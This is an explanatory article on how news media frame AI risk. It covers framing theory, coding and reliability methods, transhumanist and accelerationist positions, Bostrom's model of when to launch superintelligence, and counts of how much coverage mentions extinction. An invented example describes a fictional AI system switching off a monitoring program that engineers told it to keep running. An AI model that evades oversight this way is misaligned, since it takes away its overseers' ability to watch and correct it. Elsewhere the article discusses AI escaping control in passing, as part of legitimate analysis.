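# How the news media frame AI risk and portray optimistic transhumanists

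## What is a media frame, and how is one measured?

The media framing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the way journalists choose and arrange facts about AI so that a story draws attention to a problem, a culprit or a solution. Few adults have taken a course on AI, and most of what they know about it comes from news and social media. Experts disagree about AI. Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Others think such warnings distract from existing harms, such as fraud, surveillance and job loss, and a third group wants the technology built faster. Optimistic transhumanists, who expect advanced AI to help people overcome disease and ageing, are also part of this debate. Complaints that the press is too gloomy or too credulous about AI are hard to check without an agreed way of describing news stories. Communication researchers describe stories by their frames,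 though they still disagree about exactly what counts as a frame.

Researchers usually start from Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993), that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. Framing can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral charge, and American support for the other side the remedy. Not every text does all four, and many sentences do none of them.

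What journalists leave out matters as much as what they include. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions now with war probably later. Reporters covered the debate between them at length but rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Coverage can therefore look like a fierce debate even when both sides share the same frame.

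In the best-known demonstration of framing, only the wording changes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When it was described as one under which 400 would die, 22 percent did. Frames in AI news rarely differ only in wording, since a story about extinction and a story about biased hiring software contain different information. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object to calling this framing, because the word then covers nearly every kind of persuasion. Their objection is reasonable, because readers who come away from an extinction story more worried may have responded to its angle or may simply have learned something. Most research on AI news still counts such differences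 in content as framing.

Framing is separate from agenda-setting, the term researchers use for whether an issue gets into the news at all. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with the space and airtime that nine news outlets gave to each issue. The voters' and outlets' rankings of the issues were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.967. McCombs and Shaw conceded that this did not prove the media had set the voters' priorities; editors and voters may both have been following the candidates.

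McCombs later argued that framing is just a more specific form of agenda-setting, in which the media raise the prominence of one aspect of an issue instead of the whole issue. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish the two because they think the psychology differs. Agenda-setting works through memory, because people more easily recall an issue they have encountered often. Framing works by connecting ideas, as when a reader accepts that unemployment is relevant to judging a tax. In their summary, agenda-setting affects whether we think about an issue, and framing affects how we think about it. A newspaper that prints 500 articles on chatbots in schools and two on AI in ageing research has made an agenda-setting choice, however sympathetically it frames the ageing research.

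News coverage also differs in who gets to speak. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues, in *Shaping Abortion Discourse* (2002), compared nearly three decades of newspaper debate over abortion in Germany and the United States. They borrowed the term "standing" from the law, where it means the right to bring a challenge in court. By their definition, a group has standing in the media when journalists quote its interpretation of events, directly or indirectly. Being mentioned is not enough, because journalists can describe or criticise a group at length without letting it explain itself. Standing can differ between countries even on the same issue. State officials and political parties dominated the German debate, while social movements had a much stronger voice in the American one.

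In the same project, Ferree and colleagues looked for neutral names for the two sides and concluded that no "frame-free" ones existed, so they settled for the terms that two American newspapers used. Writers covering AI face the same problem. "Doomer" and "AI safety advocate" can refer to the same person, and a journalist who picks either term has already done some framing.

### Four narratives about generative AI

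Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) sorts public talk about it into four narratives, which are roughly frames that many speakers share and repeat. The existential-risk narrative is that later systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The effective-accelerationist narrative is that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, and that the existential risk is zero or close to it. Speakers who use the immediate-risks narrative focus on present harms, such as deepfake pornography, unequal access and environmental damage, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Those who use the balanced-risks narrative take both sets of dangers seriously and look for policies that address them together.

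An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that Northmere, a company that does not exist, discloses four facts on a Tuesday. Its new AI system has designed a promising drug for a fatal lung disease in eleven days, a job that takes chemists years. The system learned from the records of two million hospital patients. During a test it switched off a monitoring program that engineers had told it to leave running. And Northmere will close a laboratory where 300 chemists work. An existential-risk version might read:

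> Northmere admitted on Tuesday that its AI system, which can outpace teams of chemists, had switched off the software meant to watch it. A safety researcher said that companies are racing to build machines their own engineers cannot control, and that a stronger model could end human life. She called the release reckless and urged governments to halt the training of more powerful systems.

An accelerationist version:

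> Patients with a fatal lung disease have new hope after an AI system designed a drug in eleven days. Northmere's founder said that only an approval process from a slower age stands in the way, and that patients die with every month of delay. He dismissed a monitoring fault in one test as the sort of thing tests are meant to find, and called on regulators to remove the obstacles.

An immediate-risks version:

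> Northmere fed the records of two million patients into its new AI system and will close the laboratory where 300 chemists work. A union official said the company is cashing in on other people's data and jobs while the industry talks about killer robots. She wants compensation for the staff and strict limits on the use of medical records.

A balanced-risks version:

> Northmere's drug-designing AI was trained on two million patients' records, will put 300 chemists out of work and switched off its own monitor in a test. A policy researcher blamed all of this on the company answering only to itself, which she called irresponsible. She proposed a public inspectorate with access to the training data and the test results.

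| Version | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Loss of control over AI | A race between companies | Reckless | Halt training of stronger systems |
| Accelerationist | Patients wait for a drug | Slow regulators | Delay costs lives | Faster approval |
| Immediate risks | Lost privacy and lost jobs | A company after profit | Exploitative | Data limits and compensation |
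| Balanced risks | Present harms and loss of control | No outside oversight | Irresponsible | A public inspectorate |

Northmere did the same things in all four versions. The balanced version includes the most facts about the company but omits the people dying of lung disease. Each version gives standing to a different speaker, who supplies most of the frame.

The four labels are a little loaded. "Balanced" is a compliment, and few people would describe their own concerns as covering "only" the immediate risks, the wording Gilardi and colleagues use. Their accelerationist category also ties enthusiasm for AI to the belief that existential risk is negligible. A transhumanist who hopes AI will cure ageing but also thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster does not clearly fit any of the four categories. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) instead divides the field into three groups,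 with no balanced category: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. That study used manifesto-style texts, whose writers have good reason to be consistent. A news article may quote an accelerationist in one paragraph and a critic in the next, so measuring frames in the news requires rules for articles that mix them.

### From articles to numbers

Content analysis supplies such rules. Riffe, Lacy and Fico (2005), in *Analyzing Media Messages*, define its quantitative form as "the systematic assignment of communication content to categories according to rules", followed by statistical analysis of the results. The idea is old. Macnamara, in *Content analysis*, describes a case from 1743, when the Swedish state church counted words and phrases in ninety unauthorised hymns to find out whether they were blasphemous. (They did not differ significantly from the authorised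 ones.)

Researchers begin by choosing a sample of articles, and how they choose it can affect their results. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They searched two years of print editions, up to November 2022, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents, and found 2,594 articles. They didn't search for the abbreviation "AI" because it returned too many irrelevant matches, including authors' initials, so they missed any article that never spelled the term out.

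Researchers next need a codebook, the written instructions for sorting the material. Zai and colleagues listed six frames. Three could be used for or against AI: progress, economic consequences, and "boon and bane", which covers both euphoric and apocalyptic views. The other three were scientific uncertainty, ethics, and public accountability. A warning of extinction and a promise of paradise are therefore opposite positions within one frame. A claim that AI will soon defeat ageing could fall under "boon and bane" or progress. The codebook has no category for transhumanism, so the frame counts can't show how often it appeared.

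Coders then read the articles and apply the instructions. Zai and colleagues used eleven coders, who first completed two training sessions and three rounds of test coding, with a small revision of the codebook along the way. For every frame they found, the coders noted who was speaking and which position the speaker took. They dropped articles that mentioned AI without interpreting it, such as event listings, which left 1,588 articles. Coders need guidance even on plain words. Macnamara mentions that Chinese media once called a new Volkswagen a "pretty lemon". This was praise in China, where people associate lemons with health, but would have been an insult in countries where a "lemon" is a bad car.

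Before trusting the codes, researchers check whether different coders reach the same ones. Simple percentage agreement is a poor test, because coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure that corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two coders decide whether each article presents AI mainly as a threat. They disagree on 10 percent of the articles, and would have disagreed on 50 percent by chance. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80.

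The disagreement expected by chance is calculated from the codes the observers assigned. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers code ten items as 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two codes drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 44 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.1. This is barely better than chance, even though the observers agreed on six of the ten items.

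The correction matters most for rare things. Artstein describes a search for a type of phrase that made up about 200 of the more than 19,000 words in a text. If two people each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on 98 percent of the text, but their alpha would be about zero. A study that reports 98 percent agreement on whether articles quote transhumanists, who may appear in one article out of a hundred, could have the same flaw.

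Zai and colleagues measured agreement between coders on 110 articles with a related chance-corrected coefficient and got 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, which they call satisfactory. That is high enough to detect large differences between frames, but a gap of a point or two could result from which coder read which article. Even high reliability would not show that the categories make sense, because well-trained coders can agree on how to apply a poor one.

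The last step is to count the frames. One article can contain several, so a share of all frames differs from a share of all articles. In this case, both shares leave out the thousand or so articles that contained no frame. Entman also criticizes studies that count positive and negative statements as if all carried equal weight. A warning in a headline reaches more readers than one in the thirtieth paragraph, so well-designed codebooks include placement and length.

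Software can do part of this work. A topic model searches thousands of articles for words that tend to occur together, and a sentiment model estimates whether the language is positive or negative. Zai and colleagues used a program that does both at once, to separate reports of a cancer cure from reports of rising cancer rates. They set it to produce 100 topics, then assigned each topic to a frame by hand, based on its fifteen most typical words. They classed a topic with "firm", "investor" and "boom" among its top words as economic optimism. Such software applies the same procedure to every article, but because it works from word patterns, it can mistake a grim subject for a hostile stance, or a person mentioned for a person quoted. Human and automated coding of the same articles can therefore give different results about who dominates the debate. Large language models take far more context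 into account and can follow a written codebook, but researchers still have to compare their codes with human ones.

### The limits of a count

Counting can show only what news coverage contains. To judge whether the coverage is accurate, researchers must compare it with a source outside the news. Riffe and colleagues, for example, cite a study of advertisements shown during Saturday-morning children's television, in which women and ethnic minorities appeared far less often than one would expect from census figures. No comparable data exist for the future of AI. If a tenth of articles mention extinction, that may be far too many or far too few, depending on how large the danger is.

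Researchers also can't tell from a count why the coverage looks as it does. Riffe and colleagues give the example of an ethnic minority that rarely appears in the news. The cause could be racism among journalists, or it could be that few members of that minority work in the occupations journalists usually call for comment. Similarly, reporters who seldom quote transhumanists may dislike them, may never have heard of them, or may call company executives and computer scientists out of habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need other evidence, such as interviews with journalists or records of whom they contacted.

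Measuring a frame's effect on readers requires a different method. Entman warns that a frame found in a text may not influence its readers, because people interpret news through ideas they already hold. A survey taken after a wave of alarming stories can't by itself show that the stories caused worry, since worried people may seek them out. A better test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions of a text and then compares their answers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used this method to test the claim that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms.

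## What do optimistic transhumanists say about AI?

Transhumanists have published statements of their beliefs for decades, so readers can check a newspaper's portrayal of them against what they wrote. Transhumanists believe people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of human biology. The optimists among them expect advanced AI, on balance, to help, but they disagree about how soon it will do so, how dangerous it will be and whether anyone should slow it down.

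Transhumanist hopes are older than computers. In 1872 the British explorer Winwood Reade predicted that science would transform the human body, end disease and invent immortality. *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (Coenen, 2014) treats Reade as a forefather of the movement, followed by H. G. Wells and the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts his history of transhumanist thought some 3,500 years earlier, with Gilgamesh, the legendary king who sought eternal life.

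Coenen, a critic of transhumanism, calls it a substitute religion for part of the technology elite in another article from 2014, *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*. Some transhumanist writing lends this description support. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a universe saturated with intelligence would "wake up", which was "about as close to God as I can imagine". A journalist who prints that line is quoting him accurately, but it is one man's speculation, and the movement's shared documents are much drier.

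The best known of these is an eight-point statement by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), *The Transhumanist Declaration*. The 22 people who wrote it included Bostrom, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, who all come up often below. They hope to overcome ageing, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". They also warn that "not all change is progress" and that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of everything we value. In the fifth point, they ask for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, in the same sentence as funding for health and longer life. In the sixth, they mention duties to future generations. Transhumanists have reworded the text over the years, and this is the version that the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009. An earlier version, which Coenen quotes, was bolder in claiming that technology "will" radically change humanity, while in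 the 2009 version they only envision the possibility of broadening human potential.

More, a philosopher, gave the movement much of its vocabulary. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), he uses "extropy" for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, and says the term is a metaphor, not a real force. His main contribution to policy is the proactionary principle, which he first drafted after a 2004 summit where Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey were keynote participants. He was responding to the precautionary principle. One well-known version of it, from 1998, requires precautions against a possible harm even before science has established the cause, and makes the people who want to go ahead prove their case. More instead puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In the 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, he also asks decision makers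 to count the benefits lost when they block a technology, and to treat natural dangers as seriously as man-made ones.

He was thinking of pesticides and genetically modified crops, and the principle gives mixed guidance on AI. It puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, which counts against restricting AI for fear of extinction. But it also puts irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. More wants societies to learn by acting and then compensate people for the damage, which works for a bad pesticide but not if nobody is left. Someone could therefore accept the principle for crops and still want limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

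More himself opposes a moratorium on advanced AI. His essay *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*, as summarised in *AI apocalypse* (2023), argues that China and Russia would probably ignore a ban, that progress would jump once it ended because computer hardware would have kept improving, and that medical research would suffer in the meantime. At an online debate in January 2026, he stressed the danger of not using artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, since ageing is on course to kill everyone now alive. Mindplex's report of that debate, *An extropian festival* (2026), comes from an openly transhumanist writer.

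Even so, according to the transhumanist writer Prisco, More doubts that today's language models will soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing, and he expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology. Kurzweil is far more confident. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, though he includes a chapter on the dangers. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the declaration, discusses how hard it is to make AI reliable and how it could disrupt markets and governments. The futurist David Wood thinks More has posed a false choice. In *The rise of AI* (2023), Wood objects to the suggestion that humanity must either take fright and stop AI or see the benefits and hurry.

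### Other optimists

Optimistic transhumanists differ from effective accelerationists, with whom they are easily confused. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 with founders who used pseudonyms. They want AI developed as fast as possible and appeal to thermodynamics to argue that the universe tends towards greater intelligence. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life and that this distinguishes them from transhumanists. This is a large difference, because transhumanists who want to defeat ageing want particular living people to survive. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes e/acc as having taken over the role of promoting AI optimism from the big laboratories. The essay endorses the movement's emphasis on growth and innovation but finds its picture of the future lacking.

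The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is an optimist about business and markets. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. *The Stories We Govern By* notes that he judges people by their capacity to build and innovate, and often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". In another essay, published by his investment firm a16z, he compares campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who sincerely wanted alcohol banned under American Prohibition and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. He grants that the Baptists may be right and deserve an answer, then connects the fear of killer AI to the myth of Prometheus. The Transhumanist Declaration, by contrast, lists reducing existential risk among its urgent priorities. Andreessen has helped make his kind of optimism harder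 to distinguish from transhumanism, since he names both Kurzweil and the founders of e/acc among his manifesto's "patron saints".

Other optimists are more cautious. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen in 2023 by proposing to speed up technologies that mainly protect people, such as vaccines and computer security, while taking seriously the chance that AI could end humanity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a century of scientific progress happening in a decade in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In 2026 he published an essay about what could go wrong, including AI escaping control and people losing their jobs. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström faults Amodei for caricaturing people who are more worried than he is, but praises him for discussing the risk so openly.

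These positions overlap, and one person can hold two of them. But a reporter can't learn what transhumanists think about ageing from Andreessen's views on growth, or what More thinks from e/acc's statements about the will of the universe.

### Early warnings

Many of the early warnings about AI came from transhumanists. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, offered a precedent. In the 1980s Eric Drexler promised that it would bring material abundance and, by about 2040, indefinite lifespans. He also described how self-replicating machines might multiply out of control and destroy everything, a scenario known as "grey goo". Nick Bostrom helped write the Transhumanist Declaration and then, in 2014, published *Superintelligence*, which did much to make AI risk a serious academic subject.

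Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind more dramatically. In the late 1990s and early 2000s he was active on the Extropians mailing list alongside More, Sandberg and Vita-More, and for a time he enthusiastically promoted superintelligence. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He refused to sign that month's open letter calling for a pause because he thought it asked for too little. In 2025 he and Nate Soares called for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

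Yet Yudkowsky has not given up on technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity prepare for it. That proposal is itself strongly transhumanist. Much of their dispute with More is therefore about timing and whether anyone can make the technology safe. At the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky defended a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, while others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. Vita-More said "We're not aligned", but also observed that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

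### The cost of delay

The most distinctive transhumanist argument about AI is that delay kills people. Andreessen states it in its angriest form, calling deaths that AI could have prevented a kind of murder. The calmer version fits on one line. Take someone with *r* years left to live, who would live *L* years if advanced AI went well, and let *p* be the probability that it kills everyone. Without AI this person can expect *r* years. With it, they can expect (1 − *p*) × *L*. Building AI now therefore beats never building it when

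*p* < 1 − *r*/*L*

With 40 years left and 1,000 to gain, the limit is 96 percent. Bostrom gets 97 percent by using 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The limit depends mostly on *L*. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

Bostrom uses the 97 percent figure to argue for a different comparison, not as a recommendation. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thinks it is more like a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. His reasoning is that about 170,000 people die every day, and people would keep dying if superintelligence were not built.

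Delaying AI to make it safer can increase people's expected years of life, much as a patient can benefit from waiting for a better surgeon. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, that five more years of safety work would cut this to 15 percent, and that a successful launch gives everyone alive 1,000 more years. Launching now gives each person 800 expected years. If 1 percent of people die each year, about 95 percent survive the five-year wait, so waiting gives 0.95 × 0.85 × 1,000, or about 808 years, plus the years lived during the wait, for a total of about 813. If the death rate is high enough, launching now gives more expected years than waiting.

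| Share of people who die each year | Launch now (20% risk) | Wait five years (15% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 800 years | 824 years |
| 1% | 800 years | 813 years |
| 2% | 800 years | 773 years |
| 2.5% | 800 years | 754 years |

As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than the yearly death rate times the chance of success. Here each year of waiting cuts the risk by one percentage point. That is enough at 1 percent mortality, where the cut must exceed about 0.8 points, but not at 2 percent, where it must exceed about 1.6.

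The death rate matters a great deal, and Bostrom's looks too high for estimating the deaths from a short delay. He uses 2.5 percent a year, which is one divided by the 40 years an average person has left. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. The figures differ because most people die late in life, while a constant rate treats death as equally likely every year. Over a delay of a few years the lower figure is closer to the truth, so Bostrom's model predicts about three times too many deaths. The lower figure would rise slowly as today's population aged.

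His formula for the best waiting time shows how much this can change. If *m₀* is the yearly death rate before AI, *m₁* the rate after it, *p₀* the risk today and *s* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, then

best wait = (1/*s*) × ln[ *p₀*(*m₀* + *s*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. A fall from 20 to 15 percent over five years makes *s* about 0.058. Under the formula, the best choice is then to launch immediately if the death rate is Bostrom's 2.5 percent, or to wait about six and a half years if it is 1 percent.

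Most of the complications Bostrom adds favour a later launch. He includes an aversion to risk, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He also lets people care less about the distant future, which usually lengthens the wait but can shorten it if life after AI would be much better than life now. But giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

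Bostrom's most useful addition is to separate the years before AGI exists from the period just after. Safety researchers today have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. Once they can study the system itself, Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months and then diminishing returns. He therefore thinks a pause would do the most good once the system exists, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. Häggström counts this as accelerationism, which is a good description of the advice to reach AGI quickly but a poor one of the advice about deployment.

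### Objections

Bostrom's calculations include only people alive today. In a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned a second analysis focused on existential risk but set it aside because of length. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed from existing. On that view, cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 percent would justify a delay of far more than five years.

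Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* differs from his 2014 book more in the question it asks than in its answer. Outsiders could easily read it as a change of mind, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls it a "striking evolution" from the book's caution. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not defend a focus on existing people as the correct view overall, only as one component of a reasonable view. One commenter replied that this was like working out what a person should do if they wanted to live and didn't mind killing others. Bostrom answered that governments already care much more about living citizens than about people who may exist in future millennia. He is right about governments, but this doesn't show that their priorities are good.

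Including future generations lowers the acceptable risk, but not necessarily to zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AI against other threats that could destroy civilisation during a delay, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the objection itself. If AI replaced humanity but had conscious lives worth living, the future would not be empty, and a strict utilitarian would need a further argument for delay, though most people would presumably not be reassured.

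Other critics object that Bostrom counts years of life and ignores what people want. Many people care more about their children's futures or the world's survival than about living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit complains in the LessWrong discussion that a planner is deciding on the surgery without consulting the patient. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. Häggström thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a strong point, but a global ban would also bind people who would rather take the risk, including the terminally ill, without their consent.

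The benefits are uncertain too. The argument depends on AI delivering an enormous *L* before anything else does. If More is right that today's systems will not solve ageing soon, pausing them would cause fewer deaths. Several LessWrong commenters asked why humanity shouldn't put its effort into longevity medicine or cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but finds progress in longevity medicine slow so far and sees little public interest in cryonics. Others said he had left out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Counting those would lower the acceptable risk, possibly by a lot.

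The case for waiting also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. In the example above, a five-year delay cut it from 20 to 15 percent. If the delay cut it only to 19 percent, launching now would give the longer life expectancy even at 1 percent mortality (800 years against about 775). If the delay cut it to 10 percent, waiting would be better even at 2 percent mortality (about 818 years against 800). Nobody knows which of these reductions is closest to the truth. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including secret military projects, a rush of progress when it ends and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He thinks a leading developer that voluntarily gives up some of its head start runs fewer of these risks than a government that imposes a moratorium, but he admits such leads currently amount to a few months.

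## How much AI coverage is about human extinction?

A common complaint about AI journalism is that it dwells on human extinction. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley write that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm, but think frightening rhetoric pushes politicians towards rules that would block useful inventions.

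They support the claim with examples. In June 2023 TIME advertised its cover story on AI with the words "The End of Humanity". A month later the Guardian ran a headline about everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. They also quote essays by Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and several newspaper columnists. But a list of alarming articles can't show what share of the coverage they made up, which would require counting the less alarming articles too. Someone looking for stories about deepfakes or cheating students could easily compile a list just as long.

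### The largest count

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 terms such as "chatbot", "facial recognition" and "driverless car". They kept only articles from national news outlets with a rating for political bias, and couldn't retrieve nearly three-quarters of what they found because of paywalls and dead links. The remaining 42,853 articles came from 168 outlets in 27 countries, and 43 percent were American.

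OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first judged whether each article described any effect of AI, good or bad, and then wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm the article reported. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of them by hand, starting with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for extinction, but they added categories as needed. Their agreement was very high (alpha = 0.97). GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

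The table shows the six categories that Allaham and colleagues analysed. The last column gives each category's share of all 42,853 articles, rather than of the 16,312 that reported a harm. An article can count towards several rows.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election disinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
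| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, biased decisions | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, collapse of civilisation | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,180 articles. Economic harms such as job losses, only one part of the societal category, appeared in about three and a half times as many. If "most of the attention" means most articles, or even most articles about risk, the claim is wrong by a wide margin for this period.

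Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms into twelve categories but dropped six from the analysis because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognising them. Including all twelve would change the ranking slightly. One of the dropped categories, which covers malfunctions, security flaws and misuse in critical systems, accounted for 14 percent of all the harms. Existential risk accounted for 3.5 percent, which put it ninth of the twelve.

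GPT-4o also made mistakes with the remaining categories. Its scores on the hand-sorted harms imply that it applied the existential label about 48 times, compared with the researchers' 38. It missed only two real cases but added about a dozen false ones, so 7.2 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. Oddly, the instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI. Either this is a misprint or the model relied on the label rather than the definition, since it could hardly have found 36 of the 38 cases otherwise.

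A better defence of the technopanic claim is that the figures are averages over 34 months, which could hide a later rise. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues date the turning point to February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They say journalists had mostly written about matters such as copyright and cheating before then. If no article from the first 13 months mentioned existential risk, and articles were spread evenly over the whole period, the share for the remaining 21 months would be about 12 percent of articles reporting a harm. The true figure is probably lower, because journalists wrote less about AI in 2022. The share could still have been far higher for a few weeks around the open letters of March and May 2023, but Allaham and colleagues give no monthly figures to check this.

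### Three percent or ten percent?

Even with an accurate count, the percentage of articles that mention extinction depends on whether the total is all AI coverage or only coverage of AI risk. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in a month, of which 300 mention a risk and 30 mention extinction. Extinction then appears in 3 percent of AI coverage and 10 percent of risk coverage. Neither percentage shows how many of the 30 articles were on a front page or how many people read them.

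Extinction's share of reading could be much larger than its share of articles. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Steve Rose, a Guardian editor, who said that his feature on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. If this ratio held everywhere, so that each of the 30 extinction articles had 10,000 readers and each of the other 970 had 2,000, extinction would make up 3 percent of the articles but 13 percent of the reading, and 36 percent of the reading about risk. To reach half of the reading about risk, the extinction articles would need nine times as many readers each as the other risk articles, or about 13 times as many with the proportions in the 27-country sample.

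Nobody has published the real ratio. One pair of features in one newspaper can't establish it, and neither can the other case Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mention, a Financial Times column on "God-like AI" that was the site's most-read story the day it appeared. But these cases show why someone could sincerely believe that extinction dominates the news, because the articles people read, share and remember are a small and unrepresentative selection. The sample may also include too few of these articles, because the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, which published several of the examples, put most of their articles behind a paywall.

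Stories that raise existential risk can also be counted as a share of all news. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that the share of stories mentioning AI in more than 1,600 English-language outlets stayed at around 10 percent from January 2025 to June 2026. If 2.8 percent of those stories raised existential risk, as in the earlier sample, that would be about one news story in 360, and someone who read 30 stories a day would come across one about every twelve days. This is only a rough estimate, since the two samples cover different outlets and years. The 2.8 percent figure also doesn't reflect growth in AI coverage. If that coverage doubles and the percentage stays the same, readers see twice as many stories about extinction.

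To calculate what share of risk coverage is about extinction, researchers must first decide which articles are about risk. Keyword searches are a poor way to identify them. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) describes an article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had referred to its "beneficial use". A language model that reads the whole article should avoid this mistake. But Allaham and colleagues count an article on homework that mentions extinction in one sentence the same as a cover story about extinction. Their 7.2 percent is therefore the share of risk articles that mention existential risk at all, and the share mainly about it is presumably smaller.

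### Countries and politics

Few articles reporting a harm mentioned existential risk in any region. The share was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. Societal risks were the most common in every region, ranging from 43 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Africa. The sample represents some regions poorly, since more than 90 percent of the Middle Eastern articles came from Israel and no articles came from Latin America.

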